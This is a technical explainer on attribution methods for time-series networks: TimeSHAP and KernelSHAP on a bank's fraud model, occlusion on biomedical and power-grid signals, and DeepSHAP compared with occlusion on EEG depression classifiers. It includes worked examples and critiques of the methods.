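TimeSHAP estimates its values with KernelSHAP's weighted regression. Write a coalition as a row of ones and zeros, with $z_i=1$ if player i is visible and $z_i=0$ if it is hidden. KernelSHAP looks for the formula

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i z_i$$

that comes closest to the network's scores v(S) over the coalitions. It minimises the sum of squared errors, with each coalition S weighted by

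$$\pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)} .$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the coefficients $\phi_i$ are exactly the Shapley values, provided the regression uses every coalition. Their intuition is that a Shapley value is a difference between averages, and an average is the number that minimizes squared error, so least squares with suitable weights should reproduce it. LIME, an earlier explanation method, fits the same kind of formula, but its designers chose the weights by judgement, and its coefficients are generally not Shapley values.

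The denominator is zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite. In practice, the formula must match those two scores exactly, which is the efficiency axiom in another form. Among the other coalitions, the weights favour those that are nearly empty or nearly full. With 20 players, a coalition with one visible player has a weight of 0.05, and a coalition with ten has a weight of about 0.000001. But there are 184,756 coalitions of ten, so their total weight is still about a fifth of the total for the 20 single-player coalitions.

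A made-up fraud case illustrates the regression. Its three players are a client's older logins, the registration of a new phone, and a transfer. With three players, the six coalitions other than the empty and full ones all have the same weight, 1/3. The best-fitting formula has a constant of 0.02 and coefficients of 0 for the older logins, 0.36 for the phone registration, and 0.42 for the transfer.

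| Visible events | Network's score | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| old logins | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| phone | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| transfer | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| old logins, phone | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| old logins, transfer | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| phone, transfer | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| all | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The coefficients match the Shapley formula. The phone adds 0.06 if it is added before the transfer and 0.66 if it is added after, which averages 0.36. But the regression fits poorly. For the phone alone, it predicts 0.38, while the network outputs 0.08. No other coefficients with the same total would fit better, because the two events matter mostly in combination and a sum of separate effects can't represent that. The regression's errors contain the interaction that the attribution map leaves out, so large errors are a sign that the map should not be read as a list of separate effects. KernelSHAP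 computes these errors while fitting the coefficients, but the usual plots don't show them.

When there are many players, the regression uses only a random sample of coalitions. Each run helps estimate every coefficient, so KernelSHAP needs fewer runs to reach a given accuracy than estimating each player's value separately would.

### Events, features and cells

A client's history is a table with a row for each feature and a column for each event. TimeSHAP can define its players in three ways. At the event level, a player is a column, and hiding it replaces every feature of that event with a background value, typically the feature's average. At the feature level, a player is a row, and hiding it replaces that feature with its background value in every event. At the cell level, a player is a single entry, such as the transfer amount at the last event.

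Feature-level values are necessary for information that repeats across events. If every event's record includes the client's age, hiding one event leaves the same age in all the others, so the event's SHAP value will reflect almost none of age's influence. Hiding single cells has the same weakness. The full influence of age on the score appears only when age is hidden in every event at once. The same redundancy made occlusion return a blank map for the OR classifier, and treating each feature across all events as one player removes the problem here.

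An event-level map, however, cannot show which feature of the event mattered, so TimeSHAP can look worse than it is when a comparison scores individual features. *GroupSegment-SHAP* compared several SHAP methods on artificial data in which only certain channels over certain stretches of time determined the answer. It measured the overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the cells each method ranked highest and the cells that mattered. The new method scored 0.40 on average and TimeSHAP 0.08. But the comparison used whole time steps as TimeSHAP's players and spread each step's credit evenly over all its channels, so TimeSHAP could hardly have picked out the right ones. The planted patterns also had the same shape as the new method's players, which the paper acknowledges may have favoured it.

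Cell-level players did much better in a test by Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), whose paper *TempShap* presents a method for explaining forecasting errors. They trained a recurrent network on artificial 24-step series in which one feature mattered only around step 9.5 and another only around step 17.5. A cell-level method that used TimeSHAP's players but estimated the values differently placed the two effects at steps 9.7 and 16.9 on average.

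As with Prescience's summaries of one signal, the cell values in a column need not add up to the event's own value. Zhao and colleagues note that the cell values for a feature need not add up to the whole feature's value either.

TimeSHAP computes the levels in a fixed order because there are too many cells to treat each as a player. A history of 200 events with 40 features has 8,000 cells. After shortening the history, TimeSHAP computes the event values and the feature values, then uses both to choose the cells. Each cell where an important event crosses an important feature becomes its own player, and the remaining cells go into a few large groups. With five important events and five important features, this leaves 25 single cells and the groups. The shortcut can miss a cell whose influence doesn't show up in either the event values or the feature values. For example, an unusual login location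 might raise the score in one event while that event's other features lower it by the same amount and location lowers the score in every other event.

### Pruning old events

The shortening step, which Bento and colleagues call pruning, divides the history into two players, the recent events and everything older. Two players form only four coalitions, so the exact Shapley value of the older part is easy to compute:

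$$\phi_{\text{old}}=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{old})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{all})-v(\text{recent})\bigr].$$

Suppose the score is 0.02 with all events hidden, 0.03 with only the older events visible, 0.78 with only the recent ones and 0.80 with all of them. The older events then get a value of 0.015, the average of the 0.01 they add on their own and the 0.02 they add to the recent events. TimeSHAP starts with very few recent events and moves the boundary back one event at a time until the value of the older events falls below a user-set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.025, it would stop here. Each boundary takes two new runs of the network, since the scores for all events and for none stay the same.

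The older events stay in the explanation as a single player in the later steps, and their combined value appears in the map as one entry. If 20 of 200 events remain separate, the event level has 21 players instead of 200. This reduces computation and also makes the results more stable, because the same number of random coalitions is used to estimate far fewer coefficients.

A recurrent network allows a further saving in computation. The older events are now either all visible or all hidden, so at the event level the network has only two possible hidden states at the boundary. A program can compute each state once and start every later run from one of them, processing 20 events instead of 200. In the instructions for Feedzai's *TimeSHAP* code, returning the model's hidden state is optional but highly recommended because of its effect on performance. Even without the hidden state, the code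 can explain any model that takes a sequence and returns a score, recurrent or not.

Pruning assumes that influence fades with age and that a small combined value means a small influence. Either assumption can be wrong. A single early event that still matters causes no problem by itself, because it keeps the value of the older part high until the boundary moves back past it. The danger is that older events can cancel each other out. If an old phone registration adds 0.20 to the score and years of ordinary logins subtract 0.19, the older part gets 0.01 and TimeSHAP prunes it. The map then makes the client's past look irrelevant, although a new client with the same phone and no years of ordinary logins would have scored much higher.

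If the influence of events doesn't fade with age, pruning does no harm but removes almost nothing, because a history in which every event contributes a little keeps nearly its full length. Zhao and colleagues measured how the influence of the input was spread over 24 time steps in nine forecasting models they had trained on weather, electricity-transformer and exchange-rate data. An even spread would put the average position of the influence at step 11.5, counting from 0 for the oldest. The nine models had averages between 11.4 and 14.3, and most of the individual profiles were close to flat. This doesn't contradict the result from the bank, because the windows were short and the method explains errors rather than scores. But it does mean that whether influence fades needs to be checked for each model.

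The tolerance is also larger relative to low scores. A value of 0.025 is a small part of a score of 0.80, but for a client who scores 0.04 it may exceed the entire difference from the background, in which case TimeSHAP could prune the whole history. This is a minor problem for fraud analysts, who mostly want explanations of alerts, but it would matter to someone asking why the network had missed a case.

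### What the maps of the fraud network showed

For the sequences that the network classed as fraud, Bento and colleagues could prune the history to 10 per cent of its original length, because the older events had only very small SHAP values. The latest event contributed 41 per cent of the score on average, and nearly all the rest came from other events in the most recent tenth of the history. A model that scored each event in isolation could not have used those earlier events, so the finding is a fairly good argument for using a network with a hidden state at this bank.

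The 41 per cent is an average share of credit, so an analyst cannot tell from it what the score would have been if the latest event had been the only one. In the example with the phone and the transfer, the transfer gets 54 per cent of the total but raises the score by only 0.12 on its own.

Bento and colleagues also report that the important events and features matched what fraud analysts regard as cues for account takeover. This makes the maps plausible, but it is weaker evidence that they are faithful, since an explanation can match experts' views and still describe the network wrongly.

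Event values also don't show whether the order of the events mattered. Registering a phone, logging in and then making a transfer is a typical sequence for a thief, but the same events in another order may be innocent. TimeSHAP replaces the content of an event but keeps every other event in its place. *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing attribution methods for mixing the effect of a value with the effect of its position, and estimates the two separately. With TimeSHAP alone, an analyst who suspects that the order matters would have to swap the events and run the network again.

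### The client's age

The client's age received notably high attribution, which Bento and colleagues took as a sign of possible discrimination. They then compared error rates and found that the network had a higher false positive rate for older clients, meaning that it wrongly flagged a larger share of their legitimate cases as fraud. A false positive can lead to a blocked payment or a frozen account.

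The second step was needed because the attribution had several possible explanations. Age might have a large value because thieves target older people more often, in which case using it could make the network more accurate for everyone. The high values might also come mostly from young clients whose age lowered their scores, because an average of absolute values combines the effects of being older and younger than the background. SHAP uses the network's scores but not the true classes, so it cannot measure how many alerts are wrong.

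The error rates do use the true class. If legitimate clients of all ages had faced the same rate of false alarms, the suspicion that older people were bearing more of the network's mistakes would have been wrong, however high the attribution. The map led to a hypothesis that separate evidence then supported, which is much safer than treating the map itself as a finding of discrimination. The map was still useful because a model can have dozens of features, and it helped narrow down which groups of clients to compare.

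The comparison does not show why the rate is higher. Older clients may also use different devices or make different payments, and those features may cause some of the false alarms. One could test this by setting age to the average for the legitimate older clients whom the network flagged and counting how many alerts disappear.

False positive rates can also differ between groups because fraud is more common in one than in the other. Suppose the network catches 60 per cent of takeovers in both age groups, and half of its alerts are correct in both. Among 10,000 younger clients with 100 takeovers, it catches 60 and raises 60 false alarms, a false positive rate of 0.6 per cent. Among 10,000 older clients with 200 takeovers, it catches 120 and raises 120 false alarms, a rate of 1.2 per cent. A legitimate older client is therefore about twice as likely to be flagged, even though alerts are equally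 reliable for both groups. Feedzai's *CRAI Keynote Responsible AI the TRUST Framework* (2025), a set of presentation slides, states more generally that no system can optimise several measures of fairness at once when groups differ in this way, so its owners have to choose one.

Deleting age from the data is a poor remedy for age bias. Feedzai argues that removing a protected attribute makes the problem worse, because nobody can then measure the bias. A network trained without age could still infer it from a client's habits, but its SHAP map would have no entry for age, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that the network is unbiased. A bank can at least still measure the bias if it withholds age from the network but keeps it on file to compare error rates across age groups.

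### A prediction for every day in intensive care

The fraud maps explain a single score at the end of a sequence. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) adapts TimeSHAP to a network that makes a new prediction at every step. The data covered 3,502 intensive-care patients at a Spanish hospital, 548 of whom were infected with bacteria resistant to several antibiotics. A GRU predicted the risk of such an infection daily for up to 14 days. The adapted method explains each day's prediction using only that day and the days before it, and a mask marks days with no patient record.

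The maps showed high importance for earlier cultures of *Staphylococcus* and *Pseudomonas* that were not yet resistant, especially in the first days. Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues recommend isolating patients who arrive with such a culture. A specialist clinician supported their reading of the maps, although the same cultures were also marked as relevant for patients who never developed a resistant infection. This would be expected if a positive culture raises the score and a negative one lowers it, but a summary of importance doesn't establish that they do. An equivalent of the false-positive check would be to compare, in the hospital's records, how often patients with and without these cultures later developed a resistant infection.

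## Occlusion on neural networks: biomedical signals and power-grid waveforms

Occlusion, like KernelSHAP, works on both recurrent and convolutional networks. In *Occlusion-Based Explanations in Deep Recurrent Models for Biomedical Signals*, Resta, Monreale and Bacciu (2021) used it to build mime, a method that replaces a whole signal or a stretch of one and compares the predictions before and after. A 2026 study of power-grid waveforms also estimates how much an occlusion map would change if the network's weights were slightly different.

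### Masking heart, pulse and breathing signals

Resta and colleagues trained nine networks, three on each of three datasets. Each dataset has a GRU, a GRU with convolutional layers, and a non-recurrent network for comparison. The first three networks take ten seconds of ECG and photoplethysmogram (PPG), an optical measurement of blood volume in the fingertip, and reproduce the arterial pressure over the same ten seconds. The second three use ECG and breathing to reproduce the chest vibrations that accompany each heartbeat. The last three are the only classifiers, and they label single heartbeats, each 187 time points long, as healthy or abnormal.

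The replacement value is either zero or the mean of the dataset. With a whole signal set to zero, the blood-pressure networks had these average errors on the test data:

| Hidden signal | GRU | Convolutional GRU | Autoencoder (non-recurrent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17.6 | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| ECG | 19.0 | 19.6 | 15.7 |
| PPG | 20.0 | 18.7 | 16.2 |

The two recurrent networks are about equally accurate, but the GRU's performance drops more when the PPG is removed, while the convolutional GRU's drops more when the ECG is removed. Replacing the signals with the mean gave the same order. An explanation of one network therefore cannot be used to explain another, even if both do the same task equally well.

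These figures are errors against the measured blood pressure, so they show how much a signal helps the network predict accurately, which can differ from how strongly the output reacts to it. On the validation data, hiding the PPG slightly lowered the convolutional GRU's error, from 14.81 to 14.52. Covert and colleagues define any removal method by three choices: which behaviour it measures, how it removes features, and how it summarises their influence.

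For shorter gaps, Resta and colleagues measured the change in the output itself. With windows of 25 time points (0.2 seconds), gaps in the ECG changed the GRU's output more than gaps in the PPG, by an average of 0.62 against 0.52. With windows of 75 points the two changes were equal, and with windows of 125 the PPG gaps had the larger effect (1.54 against 1.43). These differences are smaller than the spread of the results, so the test does not seem to settle which channel matters more.

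The heartbeat GRU classified 99 per cent of intact recordings correctly. Setting a window of 25 time points to zero lowered its accuracy by 13 percentage points, averaged over all window positions. A window of 125 time points lowered it by 28 points, to 71 per cent. Always predicting "abnormal" would be about as accurate, since 72 per cent of the heartbeats in the dataset are abnormal.

To explain a single classification, mime measures how much the loss changes when a window is hidden. The loss is the penalty that training minimises, and it grows as the probability of the true class falls. This makes the method awkward for a new patient, whose true class is not yet known. Because mime takes the absolute change, it does not distinguish windows that supported the class from those that counted against it. It lists a window only if hiding it changes the predicted class, so a confident classification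 may produce an empty list, since the probability can fall from 0.99 to 0.60 without changing the predicted class.

### Uses for physicians and engineers

For physicians, mime colours the background of the trace by the importance of each window, so they can check whether the network depends on the features they would use. A second display collects the most influential stretches from many patients on a 12-by-17 grid. An algorithm called a self-organising map places stretches of similar shape near one another, and each cell's colour shows how much hiding those stretches affected the predictions.

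Engineers can use occlusion to test robustness by measuring which signal's loss most disturbs the network's output and how long the disturbance lasts. In the blood-pressure GRU, hiding 0.2 seconds of ECG disturbed the output for 1.5 seconds on average, probably because the hidden state carried the effect forward. The autoencoder's output stayed within the tolerance the researchers had set.

Occlusion is better justified for the engineers' purpose than for the physicians'. A loose sensor may deliver a flat signal, and in that case the occluded input is realistic and the network's response to it is what the engineer wants to know. A physician must also infer the reasons for a diagnosis on an intact trace from the response to an artificial gap. Resta and colleagues did not test that inference with physicians, but they did compare mime with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up a network's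 gradients between a reference input and the actual one. For the non-recurrent heartbeat classifier, the two methods' top windows were the same or adjacent in 68 per cent of recordings. If each recording had eight windows, two random choices would be the same or adjacent 34 per cent of the time.

### Window length and stride

An occlusion value measures how a model's output changes when one stretch of the input is replaced with particular values and the rest is left unchanged. Evidence can therefore score zero if the rest of the input duplicates it. For example, *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) reports that removing two of 32 frames had no effect in one network that estimates heart function from ultrasound video, because the other 30 frames were sufficient.

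The window length determines how much of the rest remains. For example, a series of 50 time points is zero except for a spike at point 15 and a plateau at points 31 to 38. A classifier starts from a score of 0.1, adds 0.4 for a spike, and adds another 0.4 for at least three neighbouring points at the plateau's height. The intact series scores 0.9. The window replaces the points it covers with zeros and moves one point at a time, and each time point receives the average value of the windows that cover it.

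| Window length | Highest value at the spike | Points marked around the spike | Highest value at the plateau | Points marked around the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 7 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 15 | 0.25 | 12 |

A window of two never removes enough of the plateau, because at least three neighbouring points always remain. A window of four removes enough only when it covers points 33 to 36, leaving two points on either side. A window of eight does so in five positions, but it also spreads the single-point spike over 15 points of the map. The spike ranks above the plateau at every window length, although the classifier adds the same 0.4 for each.

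With a long stride, the result depends on where the windows start. If windows of four points start at point 1 and move with a stride of four, one window covers exactly points 33 to 36, and the plateau appears in the map. If the series shifts one point to the right, every window leaves at least three neighbouring plateau points intact, and the plateau disappears from the map. The windows in mime do not overlap, so its maps can show this effect.

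A shorter stride costs more runs of the model. For T time points, a window of w, a stride of s and C channels hidden one at a time, the number of runs is

$$1+C\left(\left\lceil\frac{T-w}{s}\right\rceil+1\right).$$

The brackets mean rounding up, so that the last window reaches the end of the series, and the extra run is for the intact input. A heartbeat of 187 points with windows and strides of 25 takes 9 runs. Ten seconds of ECG and PPG, with 1,250 time points each, take 101 runs. Halving the stride roughly doubles the number of runs, while changing the window length alone has little effect.

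Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, studied a network that predicts circulatory failure in intensive-care patients from 231 features recorded every five minutes for a week. Each record has 465,696 values, and they consider it infeasible to hide them one by one. Hiding one-hour windows without overlap would reduce the number of network runs to 38,809. But they also point out that nobody knows how long the pattern leading up to circulatory failure lasts, so medical knowledge does not determine the window length.

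### One cycle of the mains voltage

Mains voltage suggests a length for the occluded segment because it repeats. *A Bayesian Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explanations in Power Quality Disturbance Classification* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) applies occlusion to a convolutional network that recognises 15 kinds of disturbance, plus undisturbed voltage. Some disturbances are changes in amplitude, such as a sag (a temporary drop), a swell (a temporary rise) or an interruption. Others are very short, such as spikes and notches, or affect the whole recording, such as flicker and harmonics, which are extra waves at multiples of the mains frequency. The researchers trained the network on 12,960 simulated, noise-free waveforms, each 640 time points (ten cycles) long.

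At 3,200 measurements per second and 50 cycles per second, one cycle takes 64 time points, which is the window length used. Occlusion replaces the values in the window with zero, so what a shorter window removes depends on where it falls on the wave. A 16-point window, a quarter of a cycle, removes about 4.5 times as much of the wave's energy when centred on a peak as when centred on a zero crossing. The occlusion map can then rise and fall with the voltage even where the wave is undisturbed. A 32-point window always removes the same energy from an undisturbed wave, but it removes a positive half-cycle in some positions and a negative one in others. A 64-point window removes one of each wherever it starts.

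Chen, Yu and Muttaqi tested window lengths by comparing the maps with the known locations of the disturbances. For a disturbance that covers 50 time points, they compared those points with the 50 highest-ranked points in the map. The overlap score is the number of points in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. The scores below are for maps that combine results from 100 slightly different versions of the network. The last column is calculated from the published totals.

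| Window | Cycles | Overlap, all 15 disturbances | Overlap, seven localised disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | ¼ | 0.632 | 0.22 |
| 32 | ½ | 0.668 | 0.29 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.716 | 0.40 |
| 128 | 2 | 0.712 | 0.39 |

The last column matters because the other eight disturbances cover almost the whole waveform. If 639 of 640 time points are disturbed, the 639 highest-ranked points can miss only one of them, so even the worst possible map scores 638/640, or 0.997. The study's ordinary occlusion maps score between 0.997 and 0.998 on these eight. A companion paper, *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), therefore reports separate averages without them. Over the seven disturbances where the score can distinguish good maps from bad ones, a quarter-cycle window loses almost half of the overlap.

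The test supports a window of one cycle, but the stride stayed at 8 throughout, so its effect is untested. The results are also only totals, so shorter windows may have helped with the shortest events. At the chosen settings, eight windows cover each time point in the middle of the recording, and together they span 120 points. Overlap was accordingly poor for spikes (0.02) and notches (0.03). A finer stride does not make up for a window much longer than the event. The companion paper used a stride of 1 with a window of 60 on a smaller network, and its ordinary occlusion maps did hardly better, with 0.11 for spikes and 0.01 for notches.

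Segment length also complicates the study's comparison of occlusion with SHAP. On 300 waveforms, ordinary occlusion had an overlap of 0.715, compared with 0.621 for KernelSHAP and 0.639 for LIME. But KernelSHAP and LIME used segments of 16 time points, and occlusion with a window of 16 scored between 0.62 and 0.63 in the window test. Most of occlusion's advantage may therefore come from hiding a full cycle at a time. KernelSHAP also estimated the values of 40 segments from only 128 coalitions.

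### From one map to a distribution of maps

Repeating occlusion on the same network and signal gives the same map. The uncertainty that Chen, Yu and Muttaqi add is about the network's weights. Training ends with one set of weights, but many others would fit the data about as well and might depend on different parts of the signal. In one of their examples, three versions of the network all correctly recognise a waveform with both flicker and a sag, but one version's map highlights the sag, another's highlights the flicker, and the third's highlights both.

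They obtain such versions with a Laplace approximation, which turns the shape of the training loss around the trained weights into a probability distribution. The loss is lowest at the trained weights θ*, so its slope there is zero and its curvature determines how fast it rises nearby:

$$L(\theta)\approx L(\theta^*)+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^{\mathsf T}H(\theta-\theta^*).$$

The matrix H contains the curvatures. In the Bayesian view of training, the probability of a set of weights is proportional to $e^{-L(\theta)}$, and with this formula for L the distribution is a bell curve centred on θ* with covariance $H^{-1}$. If one weight has a curvature of 400, its standard deviation is 1/√400, or 0.05. If the curvature is only 4, changing the weight has little effect on the loss, and the standard deviation is 0.5.

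A full H for a large network would be enormous, so the researchers keep only its diagonal and treat the weights as independent. The variance of weight i is then

$$\sigma_i^2=\frac{1}{c\,F_i+\lambda},$$

where $F_i$ estimates the curvature from the training data, and c and λ are constants. The researchers tuned the constants until the sampled networks matched the original in accuracy and in how spread out their class probabilities were. They arrived at $c=10^{11}$ and $\lambda=10^5$, which means that no weight can have a standard deviation above about 0.003. The width of the distribution is thus partly the result of this tuning, and every sampled network is a close relative of the original.

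The program then draws 100 sets of weights and computes an occlusion map for each. A window of 64 and a stride of 8 give 73 positions, so each map takes 74 runs, including one on the intact waveform, and all 100 maps take 7,400. This took 12.8 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.13 seconds for one map. At every time point, the program sorts the 100 values. A fifth percentile of 0.3 means that the point's value is at least 0.3 in about 95 of the 100 networks. The uncertainty band is the distance from the fifth to the ninety-fifth percentile.

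### What the bands show

The fifth-percentile map, which keeps only what appears in nearly all the versions, was somewhat more concentrated on the disturbances than the ordinary map. On average, 0.691 of its total fell inside the disturbed stretch, compared with 0.671 for the ordinary map. The gain was larger for sags (from 0.58 to 0.64) and for brief bursts of rapid oscillation, called oscillatory transients (from 0.64 to 0.73). Average overlap did not improve, as the best percentile map and the ordinary map both scored 0.718.

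For interruptions, no percentile did better than the ordinary map. The voltage is already close to zero during an interruption, so replacing it with zero barely changes the networks' outputs, and combining more networks cannot fix this.

The choice of plausible networks also matters. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi trained a deep ensemble of five networks from different random starting points and averaged their maps, but overlap fell to 0.699. They suggest that separately trained networks use different features, so averaging blurs the map. In the companion paper, which used a smaller network, the ensemble did better. Its average map scored 0.30 over the seven localised disturbances, compared with 0.26 for both the single network and the Laplace average.

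A Laplace band shows how much the map would change if this network's weights shifted slightly, while an ensemble gives some idea of what another training run would have produced. A narrow Laplace band is therefore no evidence that a retrained network would rely on the same part of the waveform. Neither kind of band measures whether the map faithfully describes the network in use.

Nor does a narrow band mean that the classification is right. The researchers added noise to the test waveforms, which the network had never met in training:

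| Noise | Accuracy | Average width of the band |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98% | 0.117 |
| 30 dB | 50% | 0.138 |
| 20 dB | 30% | 0.134 |
| 10 dB | 12% | 0.155 |

A lower decibel value means more noise relative to the signal. From 30 to 20 dB, accuracy fell by 20 percentage points and the band became slightly narrower. The maps in this test explain the score of the true class, so when the network is wrong, they do not show why it scored another class higher. In practice, an operator would have only the predicted class to explain.

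The bands were more informative on real recordings from the power network of the University of Cádiz. Two neural networks trained on simulated data correctly identified sags in two recordings, and all four maps were concentrated on the sag. The widest of the four bands was for the least confident classification, which had a probability of 0.64. The average width was 0.200 across 104 unselected stretches of the recordings, compared with 0.111 for simulated waveforms. Band width distinguished real recordings from simulated ones with an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the spread of the predicted probabilities. But when the mains frequency changed to 47 or 52 cycles per second, band width was no better than guessing (0.54 and 0.48), and the spread of the probabilities worked better (0.73 and 0.80). An operator would need to watch both measures to be warned that the neural network is outside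 familiar conditions.

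## SHAP and occlusion on one network: depression and EEG

When SHAP and occlusion explain the same trained network, any difference between their maps has to come from the methods or their settings. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) applied SHAP, occlusion and three other explanation methods to networks that detect depression from electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Some of the methods ranked the electrodes almost identically, but DeepSHAP, the version of SHAP for neural networks, agreed only loosely with all the others.

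### The recordings and the network

The recordings come from 140 adults at a psychiatric hospital in Zagreb, half of them patients with moderate to severe depression and half healthy volunteers. The recordings have 19 channels, each sampled 200 times per second. Šarčević and Frid cut the first five minutes of each recording into two-second segments that overlap by half a second. This gives about 200 segments per person, each with 400 time points on 19 channels, or 7,600 numbers.

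InceptionTime is a convolutional network that applies filters of several lengths in parallel, so it can respond to both short and long patterns. Near the end, it averages each filter's response over the whole segment and computes the class probabilities from those averages. To classify a person, the researchers averaged the probabilities of all that person's segments.

They trained five networks and tested each on a different 28 people whose recordings were not in its training data. Each person's segments were all on the same side of the split. Segments from one person resemble each other, so if they appear in both the training and test sets, a network can score well by recognising the person. Mean accuracy was 0.914, or 128 of the 140 people. The worst network classified 23 of its 28 people correctly, and the best classified 27.

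### How DeepSHAP works backwards through a network

DeepSHAP runs the network on the segment to be explained and on a background segment, and records every unit's value in both runs. It then works backward from the output to the input, calculating how much each unit contributes to the difference between the two scores. Lundberg and Lee built it on an earlier method, DeepLIFT, which is based on multipliers. A unit's multiplier is its contribution to the score difference divided by the difference in its value between the two runs.

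Where a layer only multiplies and adds, the multiplier is simply the weight. For a non-linear function g, DeepLIFT's basic rule, called Rescale, uses the ratio

$$m=\frac{g(h_x)-g(h_b)}{h_x-h_b},$$

where $h_x$ is the value that enters the function for the actual segment and $h_b$ the value for the background. The multipliers along a path through the network multiply together, as in the chain rule of calculus, and DeepSHAP adds up all the paths from an input to the score. The attribution of input i is its total multiplier times $x_i-b_i$. These attributions always sum to the score difference, so the efficiency axiom holds.

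The individual attributions can still be wrong. For example, suppose a single unit subtracts one input from another and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The inputs are 3 and 2, and both are 0 in the background. The difference and the output both rise from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1. The first input is therefore attributed 1 × 3 = 3 and the second −1 × 2 = −2. The exact Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can enter. The first input adds 3 if it enters first and 1 if it enters second, an average of 2. The second adds 0 if it enters first and −2 if it enters second, an average of −1.

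| Method | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| DeepSHAP with Rescale | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | −2 | −1 |

Rescale does not return the Shapley values because it never evaluates the unit with only one input visible. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, describe it as computing the exact Shapley value for the unit's total input, then dividing that value among the inputs in proportion to their contributions to the total. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) treats Rescale as the coarsest of a family of approximations that group the inputs, since it puts them all in one group. A finer rule, RevealCancel, separates the inputs that push the unit up from those that push it down, and would return 2 and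 −1 here. Captum, the library that Šarčević and Frid used, applies Rescale.

DeepSHAP repeats the procedure for every background segment and averages the maps. Suppose a second background has the values 1 and 3. The unit's difference is then −2 and its output 0, the multiplier is 1/3, and the attributions are 2/3 and 1/3. Averaged with the earlier result, they become 1.83 and −0.83. Lundberg and Lee's original version used the average input as its only reference, but the 2019 paper proved that averaging the SHAP values for single backgrounds is correct. Šarčević and Frid drew 40 random training segments for each of the five networks. Drawing more segments would not remove the error from Rescale, which is why Chen and colleagues class the method's estimates as biased.

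### From 7,600 numbers to 19

For occlusion, Šarčević and Frid used a window of 50 time points on one channel at a time, with a stride of 25, and replaced the values inside it with zeros. Because they had first rescaled every channel to an average of zero, this replaces a quarter of a second of signal with the channel's average voltage. With 15 window positions on each of 19 channels, a map takes 286 runs of the network, including one on the unaltered signal.

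Two of the other methods use gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as each input changes. Integrated Gradients averages each input's gradient along a straight line from a reference to the actual segment, then multiplies the average by the difference between that input's actual and reference values. GradCAM weights the responses of detectors in a late layer by each detector's effect on the score and adds them up. The fifth method, permutation, shuffles one channel's values among different segments and measures how the probability changes.

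The researchers first looked for moments that mattered consistently within the two-second segments. The attribution maps over time were unstable across people and across the five networks, so the researchers used averages by channel, brain region and frequency band instead. One possible cause of the instability is that the attribution methods are unreliable at single time points. Another is that the segments start at arbitrary moments, so even perfect maps would show no common pattern. Comparing different networks' maps of the same segment would help to distinguish these causes, but the study wasn't designed for that, since each person was in the test group of only one network.

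Šarčević and Frid got one number per channel by taking the absolute value of every attribution and averaging over the 400 time points, then over each person's segments, and then over the five networks. Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect. Suppose one channel has attributions of +3, −3, +3 and −3 at four time points, and another has +2 at all four. The first contributes 0 overall and the second contributes 8, but the averages of their absolute values are 3 and 2, so the first channel ranks higher. A voltage that swings above and below its background many times a second can easily produce attributions of alternating sign. Taking absolute values also prevents random errors from canceling out, so a channel that doesn't affect the network's output still gets a positive average if its estimated attributions scatter around zero.

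The later steps remove the timing and the differences between people. The 19 averages also no longer sum to any score difference, so the comparison does not depend on DeepSHAP's efficiency property.

The results also depend on when absolute values are taken. An occlusion window covers two and a half cycles of a 10 Hz rhythm, so opposite effects within it can cancel before the absolute value is taken. DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients assign a value to every time point, so opposite effects add up when the absolute value is taken at each point.

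### How closely the rankings agreed

Šarčević and Frid compared the channel rankings with Kendall's tau, which counts pairs. For any two channels, two rankings either put them in the same order or in opposite orders. With n channels, C pairs in the same order and D in opposite orders,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Nineteen channels form 171 pairs, and the last column below converts each published tau into a number of pairs.

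| Rankings compared | Tau | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and GradCAM | 0.93 | about 6 |
| Integrated Gradients and permutation | 0.89 | about 9 |
| GradCAM and permutation | 0.87 | about 11 |
| DeepSHAP and each of the other four | 0.36 to 0.44 | 48 to 55 |

DeepSHAP and occlusion therefore order about 70 per cent of channel pairs the same way, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Tau for two random rankings of 19 channels has a standard deviation of about 0.17, so values around 0.4 are unlikely to be due to chance. They are still low for two methods that are meant to describe the same network.

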